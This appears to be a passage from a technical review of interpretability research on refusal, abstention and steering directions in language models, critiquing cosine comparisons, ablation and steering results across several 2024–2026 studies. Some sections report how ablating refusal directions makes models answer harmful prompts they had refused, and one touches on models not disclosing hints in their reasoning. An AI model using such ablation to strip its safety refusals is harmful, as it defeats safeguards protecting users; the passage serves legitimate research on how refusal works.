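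Sampling noise was small. Refitting a Gemma direction on other prompts from the same category gave an average cosine between 0.96 and 0.99. Directions fitted on random samples of 32 prompts per class had a mean cosine of 0.96 with a refusal direction fitted on about 12,000 refused harmful prompts and 8,000 answered benign ones. A cosine of 0.5 between the directions for two categories therefore reflects a real difference between the prompt sets.

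Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. About a third of the 55 pairs fall in that range, and the cosines for all pairs run from −0.06 to 0.92. A clustering algorithm puts the safety, content policy and XSTest directions in one group and those for the four non-safety CoCoNot categories in the other.

Ten of the 11 directions share one pool of benign prompts, and a shared control set can by itself produce a cosine of 0.5. The directions for hate speech and incomplete requests have a cosine of 0.42, and those for crime and requests that treat the model as a person have a cosine of 0.41, so neither is evidence of a common refusal component. The CoCoNot safety direction and the four SorryBench directions have cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, so they have more in common than their controls.

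Only the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions compare prompts from a single benchmark. The other nine compare CoCoNot or SorryBench prompts with benign prompts from WildGuardMix, so they also capture any other differences between the collections. The table gives each direction's average cosine with the four non-safety CoCoNot directions, calculated from the published values.

| Direction | Source of its benign prompts | Average cosine with the four |
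|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| SorryBench, average of four | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| Safety (CoCoNot) | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

The two general safety directions contrast similar kinds of request with the same benign pool, yet one has an average cosine of 0.24 with the non-safety categories and the other 0.64. The second direction's refused prompts come from the same benchmark as those categories. The requests also differ, so the benchmark may not explain the whole gap, but we would expect this order of rows if much of the overlap came from the source of the prompts.

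### Matched questions about ignorance and safety

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences by matching prompts closely. They compared refusals of questions whose answers the model cannot know with refusals of questions that would be unsafe to answer. Each of their 213 quadruples contains one question of each type and an answerable control for each, all similarly worded.

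In the worked example, all four questions are about how to find a phone number. The unanswerable question is about a character in an invented novel, and the unsafe question is about a named person in the user's apartment building. The controls are about the Library of Congress and the building's management office. Subtracting each control from its partner should cancel the topic and sentence form, leaving the reason for refusal.

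Son and colleagues started with 600 generated pairs and kept only the quadruples for which all six models refused both questions and answered both controls. The models were the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each fine-tuned further on both kinds of refusal. This filter gives clean examples of refusal but excludes borderline cases.

At each model's peak layer, the cosine between the ignorance and safety directions was between 0.70 and 0.79. It was 0.78 in the newer Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 in Gemma-3-12B. A second set of 125 matched examples, derived from XSTest, gave 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B. The overlap is consistent across models and does not depend on one set of questions. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers then specify the grounds.

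The peak-layer cosine may overstate the overlap, because the peak layer is by definition the one with the highest cosine. The two controls are also similar enough to act partly like a shared control, although that would account for a cosine of about 0.5 rather than 0.75.

A more serious problem is that the controls also differ consistently from the refused questions in subject. The instructions for writing both types of control recommended public institutions and official processes. In the worked example, both refused questions ask about an individual and both controls ask about an institution, so both directions may contain the difference between individuals and institutions. Adding answerable questions about well-known individuals would show how much this matters.

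Son and colleagues' permutation test cannot settle the question because it randomly swaps the ignorance and safety labels within quadruples. Each resulting direction then mixes ignorance and safety, which makes the two directions more alike. Swapping the refused questions with their controls instead would give a suitable baseline.

They also trained linear classifiers to separate refused questions from their controls. A classifier trained on safety questions identified unanswerable questions with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. When trained on unanswerable questions and tested on safety questions, accuracy was only 0.58 to 0.63, where guessing would give 0.50. The gap appeared in all six models and both additional ones.

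Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety direction contains more of the shared refusal component. A difference in task difficulty could also explain it, since classifiers trained and tested on the same type reached about 0.95 for ignorance but only 0.82 to 0.86 for safety. If unanswerable questions lie further from their controls, relative to the spread within each group, even a moderately aligned classifier will separate them. A classifier trained on questions with invented names may also rely on those names, which the safety questions lack.

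Accuracy also depends on the classifier's threshold. The ignorance classifier might rank unsafe questions above their controls but score nearly all of both groups on the same side of its threshold. Its accuracy would then be close to 0.5 even though its direction transferred well. AUROC, which ignores the threshold, would distinguish this case from one where the direction failed to transfer.

Son and colleagues added each direction to the three fine-tuned models while the models processed the control questions, and counted refusals with a phrase-matching classifier. Both directions made the models refuse questions of both types. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. It may have been weak in Gemma partly because the vectors were too short. Son and colleagues used a length of at most 20, whereas Joad and colleagues used 100 in the chat version of the same model.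 Son and colleagues tested only addition, so it is unknown whether either direction is necessary for either kind of refusal.

They also split each direction into a shared part and a type-specific remainder. In a published example, adding the ignorance remainder made the stated reason mention uncertainty more, and adding the safety remainder made it mention harm more.

### What a middling cosine can mean

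In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compare nearly the same two behaviours and find far less overlap. They fit separate directions for withholding an answer (abstention) because of ambiguity, ignorance or safety. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.19 between the ignorance and safety directions, 0.16 between ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety.

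Their prompts are also matched, but differently. For ignorance, they replace a real name in a question with an invented one. For safety, they replace a harmful action and its object with a benign task. For example, instructions for picking a lock become instructions for planning meals. For ambiguity, they remove a detail such as the year of a film or replace the subject with an ambiguous name. The prompts in each pair share a template, but the three sets come from different question collections and have different controls.

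With separate controls, the controls should add almost no overlap, so a cosine of 0.19 could reflect a small shared component, as Itai and colleagues interpret it. This is well above the cosine between random vectors, but random vectors are a weak baseline for fitted directions. The directions being compared also come from different layers, because each was taken from the layer where steering worked best. For example, the ignorance direction comes from layer 19 and the safety direction from layer 17.

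The cosine between ignorance and safety is thus 0.19 in one study and 0.70 to 0.79 in the other. Both studies use invented names to represent ignorance and harmful or intrusive requests to represent safety. They use different models and choose layers differently, with Son and colleagues reporting the layer where the overlap is greatest. But prompt design probably accounts for much of the gap, because Son and colleagues keep the topic the same across both types of refusal and use similar controls for each. A cosine between two refusal directions therefore depends on the datasets and the model as well as on the two behaviours.

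A cosine around 0.5 has several possible explanations. The two directions may share a component related to refusal while each also has a component of its own. They may also overlap because they were fitted with the same control set or prompt source, or because both contrasts contain the same difference unrelated to refusal. Several of these explanations probably apply at once to the results of Joad and colleagues. Resampling rules out sampling noise as the main reason their cosines are below 1.

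A cosine of 0.5 does not measure the fraction of their mechanism that the two behaviours share. Even if they use the same mechanism, the cosine could be this low because the two datasets also capture different topics and forms of request. To support the claim that the behaviours share part of their mechanism, a researcher could fit the two directions with separate controls, show that directions for unrelated behaviours overlap less, and test whether each direction affects the other behaviour.

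### Adding and ablating the category directions

Joad and colleagues ran the last of these tests by adding their 11 directions one at a time. They tested 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts and used WildGuard, a trained classifier, to judge the answers. At the strengths they report, almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of benign ones. They conclude that different refusal directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses.

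There are exceptions outside Gemma. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, Llama refused 65% of harmful and 70% of benign prompts, and Qwen refused 50% and 47%. The unsteered rates were 50% by construction, so the direction had essentially no effect in Qwen.

The agreement is also weaker at lower strengths. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, followed by the rate on benign prompts. All the vectors have length one before scaling, so each column compares interventions of equal size in Gemma.

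| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94%, 22% | 98%, 65% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| XSTest | 96%, 24% | 95%, 65% | 100%, 96% | 100%, 98% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95%, 24% | 95%, 38% | 100%, 66% | 100%, 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% | 98%, 88% |

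At strength 30, the XSTest direction and the one for treating the model as a person both made Gemma refuse 95% of harmful prompts, but the XSTest direction also made it refuse 65% of benign prompts, compared with 38% for the other. The directions have nearly the same effect only when the model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strengths but still describe the trade-off as shared.

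It is unclear where these curves start. The paper states that the unsteered model refused 50% of both harmful and benign prompts. If so, a push of strength 10 raised refusal of harmful prompts to between 89% and 97%, depending on the direction, and lowered refusal of benign ones to between 20% and 29%. Adding a refusal direction is unlikely to make a model refuse fewer benign prompts, so this sweep may have had a different baseline.

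The directions did affect the wording of refusals. In Gemma, the directions for treating the model as a person and for requests beyond its abilities produced refusals that always cited the model's limitations. Most safety directions produced refusals that nearly always cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Qwen, for example, the direction for treating the model as a person mostly produced safety-style refusals.

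The ablation results varied much more. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts in a common test pool that were no longer refused after ablation.

| Prompts used to fit the ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| XSTest | 91.8 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
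| Equal numbers from all 11 categories | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions with clear refusals, from all categories | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| 32 selected WildGuardMix prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

The two rows that combine categories are averages over five random draws. The Llama figures are probably too high because the test pool contained prompts that a Qwen model refuses, and Llama may answer some of those without ablation.

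In Gemma, every single-category direction was nearly useless for ablation, although adding the same directions made the model refuse almost everything. Combining categories helped in Gemma, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a common core of refusal. Their summary table lists 87.1% for Qwen, 69.5% for Llama and 81.1% for Gemma under a direction built by sampling all 11 categories in turn, but in their detailed results the Qwen figure comes from the 32 selected WildGuardMix prompts, and the other two are the best of the five draws of short questions. Sampling the categories equally had a smaller effect, and in Qwen the results ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% across the five draws.

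The form of the prompts and how researchers select them seem to matter at least as much as the number of categories they cover. The general safety direction and the selected set both use WildGuardMix prompts, with 32 per class, but in Gemma the general safety direction removed 1.8% of refusals and the direction from the selected set removed 75.8%. The selected set used the dataset's own labels for whether a recorded response was a refusal. Short questions with clear refusals also worked better than an unfiltered mix in all three models. The methods differ in several ways at once, so these results don't identify which difference is responsible.

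In a separate test, Joad and colleagues ablated one safety-derived direction and measured the remaining refusals in each category. Gemma then refused at most 15% of prompts in the safety and XSTest categories, but 34% to 45% in the four non-safety categories. The non-safety refusals therefore depend at least partly on something outside that direction.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features. In each of three Gemma layers, nearly 900 of the 1,000 features most associated with refusal were the same for all 11 categories. Most of these shared features may have little to do with refusal, because steering worked best with about ten features per category and got worse as lower-ranked ones added noise. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence of a common core than it seems.

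### Steering on prompts unlike the fitting data

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) reported that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs, even within the dataset it came from. Accidental features of the examples accounted for some of this variation. Vectors often still worked after reasonable changes to the prompt, but for several behaviours they did not.

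Itai and colleagues tested whether matched training pairs give a better direction. They fitted abstention directions on their matched pairs and on prompts from unrelated collections, such as harmful instructions from one benchmark and ordinary tasks from another. Each direction used 64 pairs, and the added vectors had the same length. The matched directions had a larger effect on abstention for ambiguity, ignorance and safety, whether the researchers added or subtracted them.

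This supports the view that unmatched datasets put irrelevant differences into a direction. However, the test prompts came from the collection used to fit the matched directions, so only the unmatched directions were tested on a new collection. A test on a third collection would show whether matching gives a better direction in general or only a better fit to this kind of prompt.

A direction that transfers may still need its strength recalibrated. Joad and colleagues found that adding a vector of length 60 along the hate speech direction made Gemma refuse all benign prompts, while adding one of the same length along the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse fewer than half. The scale also changes between models. Itai and colleagues found that their fitted vectors were about a tenth as long in Llama-3.2-3B as in Qwen3-4B, and tested strengths of 0.25 to 8 on Llama and 2 to 32 on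 Qwen. Choosing the strength on a small validation set from the new data keeps a badly chosen strength from being mistaken for a poor direction, but the final test then needs separate prompts.

### Better recognition or a lower threshold

A steered model that warns or refuses more often may have become better at recognising danger, or it may simply need less evidence before it reacts. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of dangerous cases that trigger a warning and F the share of safe cases that do. With z for the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution,

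d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model separates dangerous from safe cases. The criterion, c, is the model's threshold for warning, and a lower value means it warns more readily. The formulas assume that the evidence for each group is normally distributed with the same spread.

For the hate speech direction in Gemma, the rates from Joad and colleagues give d′ = 2.3 and c = −0.4 at strength 10, and d′ = 1.7 and c = −1.2 at strength 30. Increasing the strength to 30 lowered the model's threshold for refusal and also made it worse at distinguishing harmful from benign prompts. At strength 60, the model refused all prompts, both harmful and benign.

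Itai and colleagues measure both kinds of error as well. Adding an abstention direction at the middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about invented names, as intended, but also on answerable questions in all three categories. A lower threshold for abstaining would produce the same pattern, although sensitivity may also have changed. For safety, the unsteered model already refused every harmful test prompt, so adding the direction could only increase over-refusal.

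In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) applies the method to caution about physical hazards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text, interprets photographs of buildings after earthquakes, then assigns a green, yellow or red safety rating. Without steering, the model gave a red rating to only 27% of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test set, and to none of the other 28.

Zhou's fear direction transferred from emotional pictures to a very different task. Zhou fitted it on pictures that showed no structural damage, then added it unchanged during the building task, which raised the share of unsafe buildings rated red to 75.7%. Subtracting the direction eliminated red ratings. Neither a random direction of the same length nor a happiness direction had a significant effect, so among the directions tested, the effect was specific to fear.

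The improvement came from a lower threshold, not from better recognition of damage. The criterion fell by 1.515, from 1.354 to about −0.16, while d′ fell from 1.521 to about 1.03. These values imply that about 10 of the 28 other buildings also received a red rating. For a safety inspector, finding 18 more unsafe buildings may well be worth ten unnecessary warnings.

It is unclear whether sensitivity became worse. The unsteered model made no false alarms, and z(0) is infinite, so Zhou adds a small standard correction to the counts before calculating d′. With only 28 buildings in that group, the unsteered model's sensitivity depends heavily on this correction.

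The location of the effect also makes it harder to interpret as a change in threshold. Steering only the stage that interprets the photographs produced 94.4% of the full effect, so the fear direction may make the model's description of the damage more alarming, while the second stage may apply much the same threshold as before. A signal detection analysis of the final ratings cannot distinguish this from a change in the threshold itself. Giving the unsteered second stage descriptions of the same damage, written with and without fear steering at the first stage, would help to separate the two explanations.

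## Why overlap and steering effect can disagree

When Joad and colleagues added their 11 refusal directions one at a time, nearly all of them made Gemma refuse almost everything, although some of the directions were almost perpendicular to each other. This can happen because the effect of adding a vector also depends on how the later layers process it, which a cosine between two vectors does not measure.

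### The effect of a small push

Let B(h) be a score for the behaviour as a function of the activation h at the steered layer, for example the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. For a small push,

B(h + αv) ≈ B(h) + α (g · v)

Here g is the gradient of the score B at h, and it points in the direction of fastest increase. To first order, only the component of v along g changes the score.

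Two unit vectors can have equal effects on the score even if their cosine is only 0.09. This happens when each has a component of 0.3 along g and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other. Two unit vectors can also have a cosine of 0.95 when only one of them affects the score. For example, a unit vector u perpendicular to g has no effect, but a vector with components of 0.3 along g and 0.954 along u does.

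In general, if two vectors of length one have components a and b along g, and the remaining parts have a cosine of c with each other, then

cos(v, w) = ab + c √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two unit vectors each have a component of 0.3 along the gradient g, they have equal effects, but their cosine can be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. If both components are 0.95, the cosine must be at least 0.8. A low cosine therefore rules out equal effects only for vectors that lie close to the gradient. A vector far from the gradient can still steer well. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a component of 0.3 along g is about 19 times the typical value for a random vector.

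Extremely high cosines do limit the disagreement. Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, and their effects can differ by at most that distance times the length of g. At a cosine of 0.95 the distance is 0.32, so one vector could have a component of 0.3 along g while the other has no effect. At a cosine of 0.9999 the distance is 0.014.

The same reasoning applies to direct transfer. If a researcher adds a small multiple of v_A to checkpoint B, the remaining effect, measured on the score, is about

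(g_B · v_A) / (g_A · v_A)

The refitted direction v_B does not appear in this formula, so the cosine between v_A and v_B matters only to the extent that v_B resembles g_B. A researcher can compute g_B by backpropagation on a few prompts and estimate the effect of v_A before steering.

For ablation, the first-order change is −(h · r̂)(g · r̂), which is small if either factor is small. This may be why some refusal directions induced refusal in Gemma when added but removed few refusals when ablated.

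### Large pushes and several layers

The gradient describes the slope at the starting activation, and steering often moves activations too far for that slope to remain accurate. Raj's comparison between behaviours, for example, used pushes of 20% of the average activation length. If the score depended on the square of an entry that starts at zero, the gradient along that entry would be zero. A push of 0.1 would raise the score by 0.01, but a push of 2 would raise it by 4. Near a ceiling, such as a refusal rate of 100%, directions with quite different slopes produce similar scores.

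Each layer also has its own gradient. If a researcher adds small vectors at several layers, their first-order effects add up. With larger vectors, steering at an early layer changes the activations at later layers and therefore the gradients there.

A next-token gradient covers only one step of generation, but every steered token becomes part of the text that the model reads afterwards. A slight change in one probability may have no visible effect, or it may change the first word and, as a result, the whole answer.

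### The claim that steering vectors are not identifiable

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the first-order argument from one score to all of a model's outputs. They consider the matrix J of derivatives of every next-token logit with respect to the activation. A logit is a token's raw score, which the model then converts to a probability. If some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector v changes no output to first order. They conclude that infinitely many vectors steer identically, so a successful steering experiment cannot show which direction represents the concept.

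The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ need not exist. A model has many more possible tokens than entries in its residual stream, so J could have full rank, and then only v₀ = 0 would qualify. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to work for all of them. As evidence that v₀ exists, Venkatesh and Kurapath show that the activations on 200 prompts vary mainly along 57 to 139 axes. However, the directions in which activations vary may differ from those in which a push affects the model, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown the two to coincide.

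The conclusion is much safer for a single behaviour score, because each prompt contributes only one gradient. With 100 prompts and vectors of 4,096 entries, changes within a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions leave every score unchanged to first order.

Venkatesh and Kurapath ran their main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using five traits such as formality and politeness. For each trait they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, then steered with either v or v plus a random perpendicular vector. Separate classifiers scored the answers to 100 test prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated the two steering effects as equivalent when d was below 0.2. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

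This is a weak test because the random vector had length one and v was probably longer. If v had length 4, which is within the range Bodin and colleagues found on Tülu-3-8B, adding a perpendicular vector of length one would give a vector whose cosine with v is 0.97. The experiment would then have compared v with a near copy of itself.

A further test added to v a perpendicular vector of the same length and measured how much further the next-token logits moved. The addition moved Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as far as v alone had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. A vector with Jv₀ = 0 would not have moved them.

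Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count this result as support, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits even further. The ratio of the two distances ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But suppose any two perpendicular vectors of this length move the logits by the same distance s in unrelated directions. Adding the second vector to the first then moves the logits by s, while replacing the first with the second moves them by √2 · s, a ratio of 0.71. The Qwen ratios, 0.67 to 0.73, are what we would expect if the perpendicular vector moved the logits as far as v does.

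### Equal effects or equally weak effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts, the axis along which those activations vary most. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, but d stayed small.

| Trait | Llama: cosine | Llama: d | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
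| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath judge the effects equivalent, although two of the ten values exceed their threshold of 0.2. Under the first-order account, two vectors can have equivalent effects with a cosine as low as −0.54 if the component of each along the gradient is no more than about 0.48 of its length.

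But two vectors with equally weak effects would also pass the equivalence test. If v raised the trait score by only d = 0.15 over the unsteered model, the unsteered model would count as equivalent to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but their equivalence tables do not compare either vector with the unsteered model.

Another reason for doubt is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing the component for sentiment in Llama would change the cosine from −0.54 to 0.54 and, to first order, reverse its steering effect. If the signs were left to chance and both vectors steered strongly, we would expect some of the ten comparisons to show large differences. None did, which suggests that the effects were weak unless the researchers chose the signs to match.

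Some of their other results conflict with equivalence. When they compared v with and without a perpendicular vector on the kind of prompts used for fitting, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should not make it larger.

Comparing each vector with no steering and with random vectors of the same length would show whether there is an effect to explain. Raj ran both comparisons for 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. The fitted directions shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random directions. The effects of random directions can cancel in an average, so their spread matters too. In each of the four models, the fitted direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile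 of the effects of 20 random directions in more than 90% of cases.

### Transfer without alignment, and alignment without an effect

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared directions and effects in a different setting. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They then steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning.

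Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. There, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor's opinion by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The effect depended mostly on the dataset being tested. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its source dataset. The 0.97 is inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. When they were measured on separate halves of the questions, the correlation was 0.75.

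In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from GPQA, MMLU and all three datasets combined had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. The BBH vector had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.17 with them, but it still increased mentions of the hint on MMLU. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the corresponding vectors had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, and Nguyen, Cox and colleagues describe the steering effect as null. That description fits BBH and MMLU better than GPQA, where they report small gains with vectors from every dataset.

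These cosines compare vectors from different layers. For each dataset, the researchers chose the layer where a linear classifier best predicted whether the model would mention the hint. In Gemma-3 12B, this was layer 3 for BBH, 10 for MMLU and 15 for GPQA, and they added each vector at its own layer. They argue that the cosines are meaningful because every layer adds to the same residual stream. But by layer 10, seven more layers have acted on the change made by the BBH vector, and it may have become much more like the MMLU vector. One could check this by running the model with and without the BBH vector and comparing the difference at layer 10 with the MMLU vector.

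Another comparison avoids the problem by using four vectors from the same layer, all for GPQA and the professor hint in Gemma-3 12B. Two are differences in means, with a cosine of 0.80 between them. The other two come from gradient descent and are almost perpendicular to the first pair, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. All four have similar effects, but they may again be equally weak vectors, because the main difference-in-means vector had an effect of only +0.06, with a 90% interval of ±0.09. On MMLU, the four methods gave clear effects of +0.24 to +0.28. The cosines between the MMLU vectors would be a much better test, but the published comparison of methods covers only GPQA.

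The MMLU effect also barely changed with strength. It was +0.28 at a strength of 2.5, +0.26 at 5 and +0.28 at 7.5, whereas a first-order effect would have tripled. The effect may have already reached its ceiling at 2.5, or many different disturbances may make the model mention the hint. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments did not include this test.

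### Cosines against measured cross-effects

Raj tests the relation between cosine and steering effect on a larger scale, across all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours (including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination), at seven depths in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj took every vector from the layer under test and kept every push the same length relative to the activations.

Over the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine and effect averaged 0.29 and was positive in all four models (0.21 to 0.37). To test whether this could be chance, Raj recomputed it for all 5,040 ways of reassigning the seven behaviour labels. The p-value of 0.000198 is 1/5,040, so no other assignment gave as high a correlation. But when Raj ignored the signs of the cosine and the effect and compared only their sizes, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The cosine was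 therefore somewhat useful for predicting whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower another, but almost no use for predicting the size of the change.

The first-order account predicts only a loose relation between overlap and steering effect. The effect of direction v_i on behaviour j depends on g_j · v_i, while the cosine depends on v_j · v_i, so the two agree only to the extent that the fitted direction v_j points along the gradient g_j. The cosine is also symmetric, whereas steering sycophancy may affect refusal more than steering refusal affects sycophancy.

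Measurement noise may also have weakened the correlation, because most cross-effects were tiny. Their average size was 0.036 in probability at about 42% of the model's depth and no more than 0.016 at the other depths.

### Vectors trained from different seeds

Even two vectors trained on the same checkpoint for the same task can have low cosine overlap. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained steering vectors by gradient descent on Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they gave the model inputs and outputs of a function identified only by a codename, then tested whether it could describe the function. They trained a vector for the same function five times with different random seeds, and the five vectors had low cosines with one another.

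The learned vectors also differed from the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its codename. At early layers, this simple vector worked well too.

Gradient descent changes a vector only along the gradients computed during training. If a run starts from a random vector, any component orthogonal to all of those gradients remains in the trained vector, and that component differs between seeds. Repeated runs with different seeds on one checkpoint therefore provide a baseline for trained vectors, as split-half refits do for a difference in means. A cosine of 0.2 between trained vectors from two checkpoints is not evidence of drift if two seeds on one checkpoint also give 0.2.

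Differences in means are much more stable under resampling. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found cosines above 0.99 between vectors fitted on different draws of 200 to 500 examples. But when they put the same underlying examples into seven prompt formats, the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The formats differed in whether the prompt contained the answer, an instruction or worked examples. Vectors from all seven formats shifted answers in the intended direction on average, and no format was clearly better than the others.

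### What predicts steering better

Two properties of the fitting data predicted steering success in the same experiments, which used the same model and datasets as Braun's thesis. One is the agreement between individual examples, which the thesis also reports. The researchers measured it by computing the cosine between each answer pair's activation difference and the average difference. If the individual differences have equal length and a mean cosine of c with one another, their mean cosine with the average is about √c for a large sample. A mean cosine of 0.7 with the average therefore corresponds to about 0.5 between individual differences, and 0.3 corresponds to about 0.09.

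The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two class means and computed d′, the distance between the means in standard deviations. The two classes formed tight, separate groups in the most steerable datasets and overlapped widely in the least steerable ones. Both predictors were associated with larger average effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way.

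Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of all test examples, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. To first order, g · v was negative for these examples, since the gradient g differs from prompt to prompt. If the examples used for fitting give different directions, it is not surprising that their average fails on many new prompts.

Part of the relation between agreement and effect size may come from differences in vector length. Braun and colleagues mostly added the difference in means without rescaling it. This vector is longer when the individual differences agree, because less of their length cancels in the average, and a longer vector pushes the activations further. To first order, length does not affect which examples move the wrong way, so the relation between agreement and reversals is better evidence that agreement itself matters.

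These predictors do not involve the gradient, and a direction can separate examples well even if the model does not use it. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tested four kinds of hint on GPQA and found no relation between how well a classifier predicted whether the model would mention the hint and how well steering worked. In Gemma-3 12B, the hint with the best classifier had the smallest steering effect. But the classifiers were all mediocre, so their performance varied little and a relation would have been hard to detect.

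### A readable direction that did not correct answers

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether a readable signal could be used to correct a model's answers to medical questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If at least six were correct, Liu classified the wrong ones as "overthinking", since the model could evidently answer the question. Liu then tried to steer the model away from these errors.

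A linear classifier was only modestly able to distinguish overthinking from other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger class. It found only 34% of the overthinking cases, and its balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 62.3%. The detailed results show that the 71.6% is ordinary accuracy, although Liu's abstract reports it as balanced accuracy.

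Liu tested 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, varying how the vector was built and where it was added. Accuracy hardly changed in any of them. Across questions, the correlation between the classifier's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. The same code did steer refusal, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the small changes in accuracy. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

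Liu's explanation is that the direction is entangled with the computation needed to answer the question. About 88% of it lay along a direction common to all wrong answers, and steering along that common direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the overthinking signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while random erasures raised it by only 0.3 points. The model therefore seems to depend on something in this direction, even though steering along it does not correct errors.

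The timing of the readout may also matter. Liu read the activations at the last token of the finished response. At the end of the prompt, a classifier reached only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the signal may therefore result from the error and appear too late to prevent it.

Correctness is also harder to steer with a fixed vector than refusal. A vector that makes refusal more likely can have the intended effect on every harmful prompt, but the correct option might be B for one medical question and D for the next. The gradient of the correct answer's score would then point in different directions for different questions, and g · v could average to zero across questions even if v had a substantial effect on each of them.

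## How to make a direction orthogonal to a reference direction

If two steering directions overlap, part of one's effect may come from the other. For example, a caution direction might make a model hedge only because it contains some of the refusal direction. To check this, a researcher can remove the part of the caution direction that lies along the refusal direction, then steer with what is left. Here the refusal direction is the reference direction, and what is left is the residual direction (unrelated to the residual stream). Worked examples without a named source are arithmetic, not published results.

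### The basic projection

Let v be the direction under test and r the reference, both fitted at the same layer and token position. After scaling the reference to length one, r̂ = r/‖r‖, the researcher subtracts v's component along it, just as directional ablation does with an activation:

v⊥ = v − (v·r̂)r̂

The result, v⊥, is perpendicular to the reference, so adding it to an activation h or ablating it from h leaves the component h·r̂ unchanged at that layer.

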